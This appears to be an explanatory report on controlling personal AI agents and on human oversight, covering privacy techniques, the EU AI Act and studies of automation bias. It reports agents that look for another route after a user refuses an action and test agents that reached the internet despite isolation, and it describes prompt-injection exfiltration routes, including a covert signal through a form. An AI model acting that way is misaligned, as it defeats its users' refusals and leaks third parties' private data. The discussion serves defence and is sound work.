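Lifland doubts that thresholds can work well at present, even if the law enforces them. He argues that the science of measuring AI risk is so immature that every decision to block a model would involve a disputed judgement. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he trusts companies less to weigh the risks of their own products. But he would rather limit the compute that companies may use for AI research, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous a model is.

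## What does controlled operation consist of?

Controlled operation means running an AI system within set limits on its data, permissions and actions, with people able to check, correct and stop it. For a personal agent, the most dependable controls are ordinary software limits on what it can open, where it can send information and what it can buy, because they still work when someone tricks the model. Controls on training have greater drawbacks. Differential privacy provides a mathematical guarantee but has so far made models noticeably worse, and the only reliable way to remove a person's data from a trained model is to retrain it without that data.

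The teacher in the earlier example gave an agent access to ten years of email, including a medical result that the teacher's sister had forwarded. Suppose the teacher now asks the agent to buy the sister a birthday present. The agent has to search the email for clues about what she likes, look at shops and place an order. *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop* (Bell, 2026) describes Meta's Muse as this kind of product. The medical result could leak from the model, from the provider's servers or through an agent that someone has tricked, and each route needs its own control.

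### Collecting and keeping less data

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping only the personal data needed for a stated purpose. The GDPR requires it, and it is the simplest control because an organisation can't leak data it doesn't have.

Before training, a developer can leave out users' private messages, skip websites that publish personal records and delete text that looks like a phone number or a password. Passwords matter for security as well as privacy. The UK's ICO warned in October that people may be able to extract passwords and access keys from a model's training data and use them to break into systems (Poireault, 2026, *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push*).

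Privacy filters find a phone number easily because it has a fixed format. They are likely to miss "my sister starts chemo on Monday", which contains no name or number, even though anyone who knows the person who wrote it can tell who it is about.

The same principle applies while the agent is working. If the mailbox holds 40,000 messages and a search limited to the sister's messages from the past year returns 60, the other 39,940 never reach the model. But the medical result may be among the 60, and a filter that blocks medical words would also block her remark that she wants a book about healthy cooking.

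Agents also become more useful as they remember more, which conflicts with data minimisation. The law firm Wiggin summarises the ICO's worry that agents will keep information "just because it might be useful in the future" and rapidly infer new personal information. If the agent notes that the sister avoids alcohol because of her medication, it has created a health record about her that she did not write. Krištopaitytė (2026) raises this problem in *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users*, for friends and relatives whose details end up in Muse's memory. The provider could delete such notes after each task, but then the teacher would have to explain the sister's tastes again next year.

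### Differential privacy

Some personal data will get past any filter. Differential privacy limits how much one remaining record can affect the finished model. A training procedure M has this property if

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

for every set S and every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one record. The symbols mean the following:

- D is the training data including the record, such as the sister's message, and D′ is the same data without it. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ swapped.
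- M is the training procedure, which adds random noise, so it can produce different models from the same data. M(D) is the model it produces from D.
- S is any set of possible models, for example all those that give the sister's diagnosis when someone types her name.
- Pr is the probability, over the random noise, that the finished model belongs to S.
- ε (epsilon) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be, and e is the constant 2.718. A smaller ε gives stronger privacy. If ε and δ were both 0, the data could have no effect and the model would learn nothing.
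- δ (delta) is a small extra allowance, which developers set close to zero.

Suppose a model trained without the sister's message would give her diagnosis 1% of the time, by chance. If ε is 1 and δ is 0, including her message can raise this to at most 2.7%.

The inequality also limits what an observer can learn about whether a developer used her message. By Bayes' rule, the observer's odds after seeing the model are the odds beforehand multiplied by the ratio of the two probabilities. With δ = 0, that ratio is at most e^ε. If the observer starts with even odds, the odds afterwards are at most e^ε to 1, which is a probability of at most e^ε / (1 + e^ε).

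| ε | e^ε | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73.1% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 88.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% |

These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn far less. The limits also depend on the starting odds. An observer who first put the chance that the developer had used the message at 1 in 1,000 could reach at most 0.3% with ε = 1, but 75% with ε = 8. A company that advertises differential privacy without stating its ε has therefore told its users very little about how well their data is protected.

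Even a small ε doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns. If the model learns from other patients that a certain drug usually treats a certain disease, it can guess the sister's disease from her prescription, whether or not her own records were in the training data.

### What VaultGemma cost in quality

Google released VaultGemma, an open-weight model with one billion parameters, in September 2025. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) describe it in *VaultGemma* as the largest open-weight language model trained with differential privacy from the start. The biggest open-weight models have at least a thousand times as many parameters. VaultGemma's ε is at most 2 and its δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, so an observer who starts with even odds could become about 88% certain that a particular example was in the training data.

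In ordinary training, an unusual piece of text can have a large effect on a model's weights. Google's engineers capped the effect of each piece, added up the capped effects from a batch of about 518,000 pieces and then added random noise. The noise is enough to hide the contribution of any one piece, but the model can still learn patterns that many pieces share. Google Research's *VaultGemma* explains that the noise makes training less stable, so developers need much larger batches and more computation.

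The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a somewhat larger model from 2019. The first three rows come from Sinha and colleagues. The last comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, in which Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had the models write encyclopedia articles and checked each claim against the real article.

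| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Claims in generated science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Google's team concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from Gemma 3's newer design and different training data. But Gemma 2, which was trained on the same data as VaultGemma and has about twice as many parameters, also scored about 50% on the science articles, so private training probably accounts for much of the gap.

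Ramesh and colleagues found that a privately trained model generates falsehoods rather than just leaving out rare facts. The noise spreads the model's predictions over more possible words, including wrong ones. In a separate experiment, they trained a small model on invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country. At ε = 13 or below, it learned none of them, even those that appeared 900 times in training. An agent built on such a model might get wrong which shops sell what, though it could look up some facts.

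The privacy gain is real but smaller than the first tests suggested. Sinha and colleagues gave VaultGemma the beginnings of about a million of its training passages, and it never reproduced the rest. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi then tested about 14,500 passages that appear at least five times in a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2.

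This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time and counts repeated copies separately. Google's sampling could include the same document up to seven times. The guarantee for seven copies together weakens to roughly ε = 14, and the maximum certainty rises above 99.999%. Someone whose address appears on many websites therefore gets much less protection than someone whose address appears once.

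Differential privacy also protects only training data. When the agent reads the sister's message to choose a present, the text enters the model's input, and the noise added during training does not protect it.

### On the phone or in protected hardware

If the model runs on the teacher's phone, the provider doesn't need to receive the mail. In August 2026, Meta released a model that runs locally, according to *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar* (Gangwar, 2026). A good phone can hold a model with 8 billion parameters, which takes up 4 gigabytes at four bits per parameter. The top open-weight models take up about 250 times as much, so an agent limited to the phone has to use a weaker model than one that runs in a data centre.

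Protected hardware is a compromise. The server's processor keeps the mail encrypted in memory so that the data centre's staff can't read it. It also signs a statement of which program it is running, which the phone can check before sending anything. *Meta Muse AI Agent Raises Privacy Concerns at Launch* (Chen, 2026) reports that Muse launched without Confidential VM, its version of this protection, which Meta planned to add later in 2026. Muse's first users therefore connected their accounts without its strongest privacy protection.

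Both arrangements protect the mail from the company that runs the model, but neither stops a tricked agent from sending the medical result to a stranger, and a shop still sees what the agent searches for. Protected hardware can have flaws, and a phone can be stolen or infected.

### Narrow permissions and isolation

A narrow permission lets the agent do only one thing. The mail service might give the agent a digital key that lets it read the sister's messages but not send or delete anything. If a hidden command then leads the model to try to forward her medical result, the mail service refuses the request. This protection doesn't depend on the model's judgement, because the mail service enforces the limit.

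Muse has separate permissions for connecting a shop, letting the agent read the inbox and authorising a purchase, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). But permissions usually apply to an account, not a purpose, so an agent allowed to read messages from the user's sister to find her a present may also be able to read her medical result. If a mail service offers access only to the whole mailbox, the user cannot grant less.

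Isolation limits what the agent can reach if it tries something it shouldn't. The provider runs the agent in a separate environment that holds none of the teacher's other files and can connect only to approved addresses. Teaching slides from UT Austin describe an attempt to steal a secret key from a programmer's computer, in which the attacker has to get past two barriers. One keeps the agent from reading files outside its project, and the other keeps it from sending data to an unapproved address.

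A barrier can have holes, however, as OpenAI discovered when its test agents reached the internet in July. Stolen data can also leave through approved addresses. If the agent is allowed to use a shop's website, it can type the sister's diagnosis into the gift message box.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

Willison (2025) argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that an agent should never combine the three conditions for data theft described earlier: private data, untrusted content and the ability to send information out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft.

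Willison doubts that filters can replace the rule. Suppose a filter has a 95% chance of catching each malicious message, independent of the others. If an attacker sends the teacher 50 different ones, the chance that the filter stops them all is 0.95^50, or about 8%.

The third condition is easy to underestimate because an agent can send information without sending an email. For example, it can request a picture from the attacker's website using an address that ends in the sister's diagnosis. The request itself delivers the information, even if the picture never appears.

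Meta adopted a broader version, the *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. (A session is a stretch of work in which the model keeps the same text in view.) If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check has to supervise the agent. The third property includes purchases and deletions, which can do harm even if no data leaks.

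The teacher's agent breaks both versions because it reads private mail, anyone can email the teacher, and it can contact shops. The table shows three ways to fix the agent, adapted from Meta's example of an email assistant.

| What the agent gives up | What it can still do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content: it reads only mail from chosen senders and visits no websites | Find clues in the sister's messages and write to her | Someone hacks the sister's account, or she forwards a stranger's text |
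| Private data: it has no mailbox or payment details | Compare presents on any website | Fake reviews lead it to a bad product |
| Outward action: it sends or buys nothing without approval | Read all the mail and draft an order | The teacher approves without looking |

The first fix depends on telling trusted from untrusted mail. A commentary also titled *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) calls this the big problem, since an inbox mixes spam with private messages. A list of approved senders would let through mail from friends but block an order confirmation from a new shop.

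Meta also says that the rule reduces the worst consequences of prompt injection but doesn't cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or excessive permissions. It adds that the rule fits poorly with agents that work in the background, where approvals are disruptive or ineffective. Many people would want to use a shopping agent this way.

### Buying the present in three sessions

The provider could instead split the task so that no session combines all three properties.

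1. The first session searches the sister's mail and fills in a short form with a type of present, a colour and a price range. It can't contact anyone.
2. The second starts with a blank memory and sees only the form. It searches the shops and suggests three products. It has no access to the mailbox or the teacher's payment details.
3. The third is an ordinary ordering program without a language model. The teacher picks a product, and the program sends the shop a product number, a price and a delivery address.

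Suppose a stranger's instruction reaches the first session in a message that the sister forwarded. The instruction can affect only what the agent writes on the form. A form with 20 types of present, 10 colours and 5 price ranges can be filled in 1,000 ways, which is too few to copy out a medical letter but enough to signal a single fact. For example, the instruction might be to choose red if the sister is ill, and a shop cooperating with the stranger could then read the signal. A free-text note could reveal much more, so the form has to be rigid, and the agent may miss a good present that fits none of the form's categories.

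This design also takes more work to build and use than one agent with access to everything. It protects the sister mainly from theft. The provider still processes her messages in the first session unless that session runs on the phone.

### Approval, logs and staged release

The provider makes the agent ask for approval before taking actions that are hard to undo. GeekRadar reports that Muse needs separate approval for each purchase, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a payment method. The approval screen should take the product, price and address from the actual order. If it showed the agent's summary, a tricked agent could describe one product and buy another. A card number that works once and only up to £40 would limit the loss even if the teacher approved the wrong order.

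Approval protects the teacher's money better than the sister's privacy, because the agent has already read her mail by the time it asks for approval. Approval also depends on the teacher reading the screen, and people who see many such requests often don't read them.

Logs help people find out what went wrong. A useful log lists each message the agent opened, each address it contacted and each approval it received. A business also needs this record for legal reasons because, as Heaton points out, UK law holds the business using an agent mostly responsible for the agent's use of personal data. The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks* describes a proposed scheme for agents that relies heavily on continuous documentation, monitoring and review.

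A full log would copy the sister's messages into another place, where a thief could steal them or a court could order their release. The provider can instead record that the agent opened message 1,204 without copying its text, and delete the entry after a few months. An investigator would then need the teacher's mailbox to see what the message contained. A log can't prevent anything unless somebody reads it or sets an alarm for unusual entries, such as 5,000 messages opened for one birthday present.

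Staged release limits how many people a fault can harm before anyone notices. Gangwar reports that Meta tested Muse inside the company, then with a small outside group, and planned to admit more people slowly through a waiting list and invitation codes. Chen writes that the internal tests uncovered unauthorised data uploads and a case in which Muse accessed a child's private photos. Such tests are meant to find these faults before launch, although the report doesn't establish that Meta fixed them all.

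Small tests miss rare faults. Suppose an agent sends private information to the wrong person once in 10,000 tasks. If 100 testers each give it 20 tasks, the fault has about an 18% chance of appearing. With 5,000 users each giving it 20 tasks, the fault would almost certainly appear, but by then it would have leaked the information of about ten people. Even then, the provider might not hear of it, because the person whose information leaked may not be a user.

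### Shutdown and repair

If the agent starts forwarding mail to strangers, the provider has to stop it without relying on the agent to obey. The surest way is to cancel the digital keys that give it access to the mailbox and the shops. The agent may keep running, but the mail service will reject its requests. The provider can then cancel open orders, save the logs, find and repair the fault, test the repair, and restore access for a few users first. It should also tell the people whose information leaked, including those who never used the agent.

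A provider can do this for one feature and leave the rest running. The teacher's agent might lose access to the inbox for a week but still compare prices.

Shutting down an agent can't bring back an email it has already sent. Shutdown also doesn't work when someone runs the agent at home on an open-weight model, although a mail service can still cancel the agent's key. If the provider has trained a model on the sister's message, repairing the agent doesn't remove the message's influence from the model.

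### Removing data from a trained model

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in certain cases. Erasing data is harder in a trained model than in a database, where a company can delete a row. Training spreads the effect of a person's message over many weights, which also hold what the model learned from other texts.

The sure method is to delete her data and retrain the model without it. Retraining a large model would take weeks or months, and requests arrive all the time. Developers told the ICO that retraining for this purpose would be impractical or technically unfeasible, and mostly proposed filters on the model's output, according to the ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*. A filter can block answers that contain the sister's name, but the data stays in the model. Anyone who gets the weights can run the model without the filter, and the company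 has to keep her name on a list to block it.

Machine unlearning is meant to make a finished model behave as if it had never seen particular data. The usual method is a short round of extra training that penalises the model for giving unwanted answers.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether unlearning removes private information from a model. They trained a model to memorise invented birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers for 400 fictional people, then used five unlearning methods on some of the records. After one of these methods, the model typically answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But the method had made the correct characters extremely unlikely, so the researchers recovered up to 97% of the "forgotten" postcodes by picking the least likely letter or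 digit at each step.

That attack requires the model's internal scores, which are available to anyone running an open-weight model but not to ordinary chatbot users. The model had also memorised the records very thoroughly, so results might differ for a message that appeared only once in its training data. Simpler attacks sometimes work too. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies that extracted information from unlearned models by rephrasing a question or translating it into another language.

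Even successful unlearning is hard to prove to the person who asked for it. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh, 2026) sets four requirements: the model forgets the requested data, keeps its other knowledge, doesn't reveal to outsiders that it has forgotten something, and lets the provider show evidence of the deletion. The third requirement matters because a noticeable gap around the sister's name would suggest that the model once knew something about her. None of the eleven methods tested met all four requirements, and ten of them damaged the model's other knowledge too much.

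Their own remedy improved results on all four requirements, though the model's other knowledge still fell short of a retrained model's. The remedy first uses extra training to widen the difference between the original model and the unlearned one on the deleted data. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects any draft to which the unlearned model assigns a much lower probability than the original does. The company therefore has to keep using the original model, which still contains the data. Hu and colleagues object that unlearning methods that leave the original model in place hide the information without removing it.

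A company can honour deletion requests more reliably by leaving the data out of its next model, but the old model may stay in use for months, and copies of an open-weight model can circulate indefinitely. The sister is better off if her message never enters the training data. The companies that promised Ireland's regulator in December not to train on private messages won't have to remove hers later.

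## What would operation in harmony with humans require, and does human oversight deliver it?

To operate in harmony with humans, an AI system would have to respect the rights of everyone it affects, and people would have to be able to check, correct and stop it. Human oversight achieves this only under some conditions. People catch many of a system's mistakes when they have few decisions to make, enough time and a way to check the answer themselves. They miss most mistakes when they have to approve one action after another, or when the system gives them plausible but wrong advice.

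This definition takes a side, because governments and designers mean different things by harmony.

### Whose harmony?

In June 2019, an expert committee under China's science ministry issued eight principles for responsible AI, the first of which is "harmony and friendliness". MERICS, a German institute that studies China, called the principles the most official statement to date of the country's approach to AI ethics. Under the first principle, as translated in DigiChina's *Chinese Expert Group Offers ‘Governance Principles’ for ‘Responsible AI’* (2019), developers should follow human values, promote "human-machine harmony", and start from "safeguarding societal security and respecting human rights". Under other principles, people should be able to control and audit AI, and to withdraw permission to use their personal data.

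In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate quantities that can both be high. A digital camera, for example, sets the focus and exposure by itself, but the photographer still decides what to photograph and can change the settings. Engineers, by contrast, have long ranked automation on a single ten-level scale, on which more automation always means less human control. At level 1 the person does everything, at level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, and at level 10 it acts regardless of the person.

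Shneiderman thinks that too much automation or too much human control can kill. Boeing's designers were so sure of an automatic flight control system on the 737 MAX that they left it out of the manual and did not train pilots to override it, and two of the aircraft crashed. A drunk driver has too much control, and a car can reduce it by testing the driver's breath before starting. Shneiderman accepts full automation for airbags, after extensive testing, because they have to open before a person could decide to act.

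The European Union has turned human control into a legal duty. Article 14 of its AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, in order to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the law with the 2026 changes, the people in charge must be able to do five things:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
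- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

All three sources call for people to be able to control AI and examine what it has done, but they disagree about who should have that control and for what purpose. Suppose a social network uses AI to find posts that criticise a mayor, and officials approve each deletion. Both automation and human control are high. An official who puts social order first might call the result harmonious, but the people whose posts are deleted would not; Chinese internet users have long used "harmonised" as slang for "censored".

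The Chinese principles list societal security and human rights in the same sentence without ranking them, so they don't settle such a case. Shneiderman includes privacy and social justice among his broader goals, but his two scales measure how much control people have and don't show which people have it. He insists that computers are not teammates and wants responsibility to stay clearly with people, so he would dislike the phrase "human-machine harmony" if it suggested a partnership.

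European law gives individual rights more weight, though it makes exceptions for public order. When a system identifies people at a distance, for instance by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, and a false match can do a great deal of harm in those settings.

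If harmony means respect for individual rights, control by the user is not enough. The teacher in the earlier example can stop the agent, but the sister whose medical result it reads cannot.

### What the AI Act halts and what it steers

The European Commission proposed the AI Act because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. Its *Regulatory framework proposal on Artificial Intelligence* gives the examples of a job application and a claim for a public benefit, where a person may be unable to tell whether the system treated them unfairly. The Act sorts uses of AI by risk. The examples below come partly from *Risk levels*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, and the newer dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026.

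| Risk | Example | What the law does | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Collecting faces from social media for a database | Bans the use | February 2025; two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| High (listed uses) | Credit scoring, welfare decisions | Requires oversight, records, testing and other safeguards | 2 December 2027 |
| High (safety parts of regulated products) | AI that keeps a medical device safe | Requires the same safeguards | 2 August 2028 |
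| Limited | Chatbots, generated images | Requires companies to tell people or label the content | August 2026; 2 December 2026 for labelling by older generators |
| Minimal | Spam filters | Adds no special duties | – |

The bans stop particular uses of AI. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* gives further examples, such as police software that predicts crimes from facial features alone, or a welfare agency that estimates fraud from claimants' ethnic origin. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its annual turnover, according to AlgorithmWatch, a group that campaigns on automated decisions. The ban on collecting facial images covers the method Clearview AI used to build its database.

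The two newest bans, which took effect this month, cover child sexual abuse material and realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They halt apps made for these purposes but mostly steer general image generators, which may stay on the market if they have adequate safeguards against such misuse. The regulation also states that the bans should not stop companies from developing the underlying technical abilities.

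For high-risk systems, the Act relies almost entirely on steering, most of which has yet to begin. Its duties for the listed uses were due to apply in August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them by 16 months because the technical standards were late and many countries had not set up enforcement authorities. Supporters of a slowdown complain that Europe has delayed its safeguards without slowing AI development.

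Many existing systems will be exempt from the duties for longer. A CV-sorting tool for employers that is already on sale in November 2027 can stay on sale indefinitely without meeting Article 14, unless its design changes significantly. Tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Developers therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes, including some that might make the product safer.

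Enforcement of the bans has also been slow. The bans have applied since February 2025, but in a review of the banned and high-risk lists, the European Commission noted that the enforcement rules would start only in August 2026 and that countries were still choosing the responsible authorities.

The July changes also created a conflict between fairness and privacy. More companies may now use sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health, to find and correct bias in their systems. They can do this only if no other data would work, and they must delete the data afterwards. Using such data could expose discrimination that nobody would otherwise notice, but it means processing the details that privacy law protects most strictly.

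A personal agent like the teacher's is probably not on the high-risk list, so Article 14 would not apply to it even after 2027. The GDPR would still apply to the company that runs it.

### The GDPR, NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision made solely by automated means if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The right has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents or a contract requires the decision. Even then, the person can usually give their side, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. This right belongs to the person affected, whereas Article 14 of the EU AI Act gives powers to whoever operates the system.

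EU law restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so much depends on what counts as human involvement. Suppose an employer's software rejects 400 applicants and a recruiter has an eight-hour day to confirm the rejections, which allows 72 seconds for each, without breaks. If the recruiter confirms all 400, the software has in effect made the decisions, though the employer can point to a human reviewer. European regulators' guidance therefore requires meaningful involvement by someone with the authority and competence to change the outcome. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

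The main American framework for managing AI risk is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework has four functions: governing (deciding who is responsible), mapping (identifying where the system will operate and whom it could harm), measuring (testing for risks) and managing (deciding what to fix, accept or switch off). It is mainly a method of steering, but it also advises organisations to stop developing and deploying a system with unacceptable risks until they can manage those risks. NIST does not penalise companies that ignore this advice.

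ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers how an organisation manages AI. It requires a policy, named responsibilities, assessments of risks and effects on people, internal audits, and a process for correcting faults. Outside auditors can certify an organisation that meets it. Certification is useful evidence that the organisation looks for problems, but a certified organisation can still deploy an unfair hiring tool if its assessment misses the unfairness or its managers accept it.

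All of these frameworks rely to some extent on people noticing when a system is wrong.

### How often people notice wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues tested this by asking 27 radiologists to each rate how suspicious 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) looked, while showing them suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the results.

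| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists erred more often than not when the suggestion was wrong. The results don't give an error rate for real clinics, because the AI was simulated and a product that was wrong 30% of the time would soon lose its users' trust. The table also doesn't show how the radiologists would have done without a suggestion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that did make that comparison. Compared with no advice, correct AI advice made their decisions much more accurate and wrong advice made them less accurate.

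The EU's two-person check might help. If two very experienced readers each caught 45.5% of wrong suggestions independently, together they would catch about 70%. In practice, the share would be lower because both would see the same wrong suggestion and the same misleading image, so they would tend to make the same mistakes.

Relying on AI may also weaken the skills that oversight needs. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 bowel examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced an AI detector for other examinations, and in 22.4% in the three months after. The researchers did not assign patients at random, so a change in the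 patients or the doctors' workload could explain part of the drop.

### Approving an agent's actions

An agent can ask for permission hundreds of times a day, so its user may start approving requests out of habit. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before it ran most commands. Its users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

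Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. In each session, it replaced one permission request with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic then gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which a separate AI check replaces most of the requests. The check blocked 937 of them (89%). Human review added almost nothing to it in this test, because people refused only six of the commands that it let through. Requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%) and let 110 dangerous ones through.

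These results suit Anthropic, whose product is more useful when it can work without interruption. It published them to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also found fewer serious unintended harms in real auto mode sessions than in manually approved ones, but it looked only at sessions its safety systems had flagged, and users had chosen which mode to use. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

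Researchers outside Anthropic have found similar habits. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) studied 16 people, of whom only three read permission requests carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to stop the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not explain what the command would do. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine, but the file can contain any instructions.

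Even a careful refusal may not stop an agent from doing what the user refused. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than the practitioners had asked. According to the study, agents are also built to look for another route when a user refuses a request. A user who refuses one way of deleting a folder may therefore have to recognise and refuse the next.

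### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green, an American researcher who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that they can. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Many policies let governments use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees them.
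2. People are mostly unable to provide the oversight that these policies expect.

Therefore, the policies make risky algorithms look acceptable without providing the protection that was supposed to justify them.

Oversight rules can also shift blame to the person who signs off. If a welfare office wrongly cuts off a family's benefits, managers can blame the clerk who approved the decision, though the managers bought the software and gave the clerk two minutes per case.

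Green would require a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to present evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could review the agency's case before the algorithm was used. This is stricter than Article 14, which requires that overseers can "remain aware" of automation bias, since a person can know about the bias and still have it. Explaining the system's reasons may not correct the bias either, since *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

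Green's first premise is hard to dispute, as the AI Act permits high-risk uses subject to oversight and other safeguards. The second is too strong as a general claim. Much of the evidence for it comes from experiments in which researchers plant errors and count how many of them people miss. Those experiments are the right way to test oversight, but they don't show whether a person and an AI system together do better than either would alone across ordinary cases, as the two sometimes do.

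### When oversight has worked

In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial, general cardiologists assessed difficult cases with help from AMIE, an experimental medical AI from Google. They reported clinically significant hallucinations (invented facts) in 6.5% of its responses. The cardiologists overseeing AMIE caught most of these and made fewer errors overall than without it. They could compare its claims with the patient's test results, and when they questioned a hallucination, AMIE corrected itself. But the 6.5% figure comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it excludes any hallucinations that nobody noticed.

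Less experienced people can benefit too. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, another randomised trial, students with an AI model diagnosed diseases more accurately than both students without one and the model alone. To outperform the model, the students must have rejected or improved some of its answers.

Training seems to help, though the evidence is thin. In a simulation that gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of breast-imaging cases, the more senior trainees had only about a tenth of the junior trainees' odds of showing automation bias (*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*). The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). But the July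 changes weakened the more general duty to train staff who work with AI. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough, only to support their learning.

People also oversee better when they have fewer and more meaningful decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted something different, but they show that people read the plans. Developers can cut requests by isolating the agent so that it can act freely where it can do little damage, though this is safe only if they set up the isolation correctly. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that Anthropic found isolation reduced Claude Code's requests by 84%.

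The remaining requests can offer better choices. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that lets users grant a narrow permission, such as sending email only to addresses at one company. Users chose lasting permissions 3.5 times as often as with the ordinary design, but each one was limited, so the system did not depend on users becoming more attentive.

MASAI, a large Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, focused radiologists' attention where it was most needed. Usually, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial, an AI system scored the risk, one radiologist read most of the images, and two read those with the highest risk. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported that AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for ordinary double reading, and that radiologists did 44% fewer readings. False alarms did not rise significantly. The trial involved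 real patients and a well-tested system, which may explain why its result is so much better than that of Dratsch and colleagues, who deliberately tried to mislead their radiologists.

An organisation can test whether its own oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) compares two ways of checking compliance with Article 14. An inspector with a checklist can confirm at low cost that a stop button exists and that someone is assigned to press it. A more expensive experiment can show whether that person would press it in time. Airports already run similar tests by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-rays that security staff examine.

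The employer with 400 rejected applicants could add 20 fictional, well-qualified applicants to the rejection list and count how many the recruiter reinstates. If the count is 18, the review is probably a real safeguard. If it is three, the employer should allow more time, send fewer cases for review or stop using the software to reject people.

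## Could a slowdown be enforced, and at what cost to privacy?

Governments could probably enforce a limit on the largest training runs for a few years, because those runs need thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. At first, the checks would mostly affect chipmakers, data centres and AI researchers. As training became cheaper, governments would have to check smaller computers and more people, or accept that the limit no longer worked.

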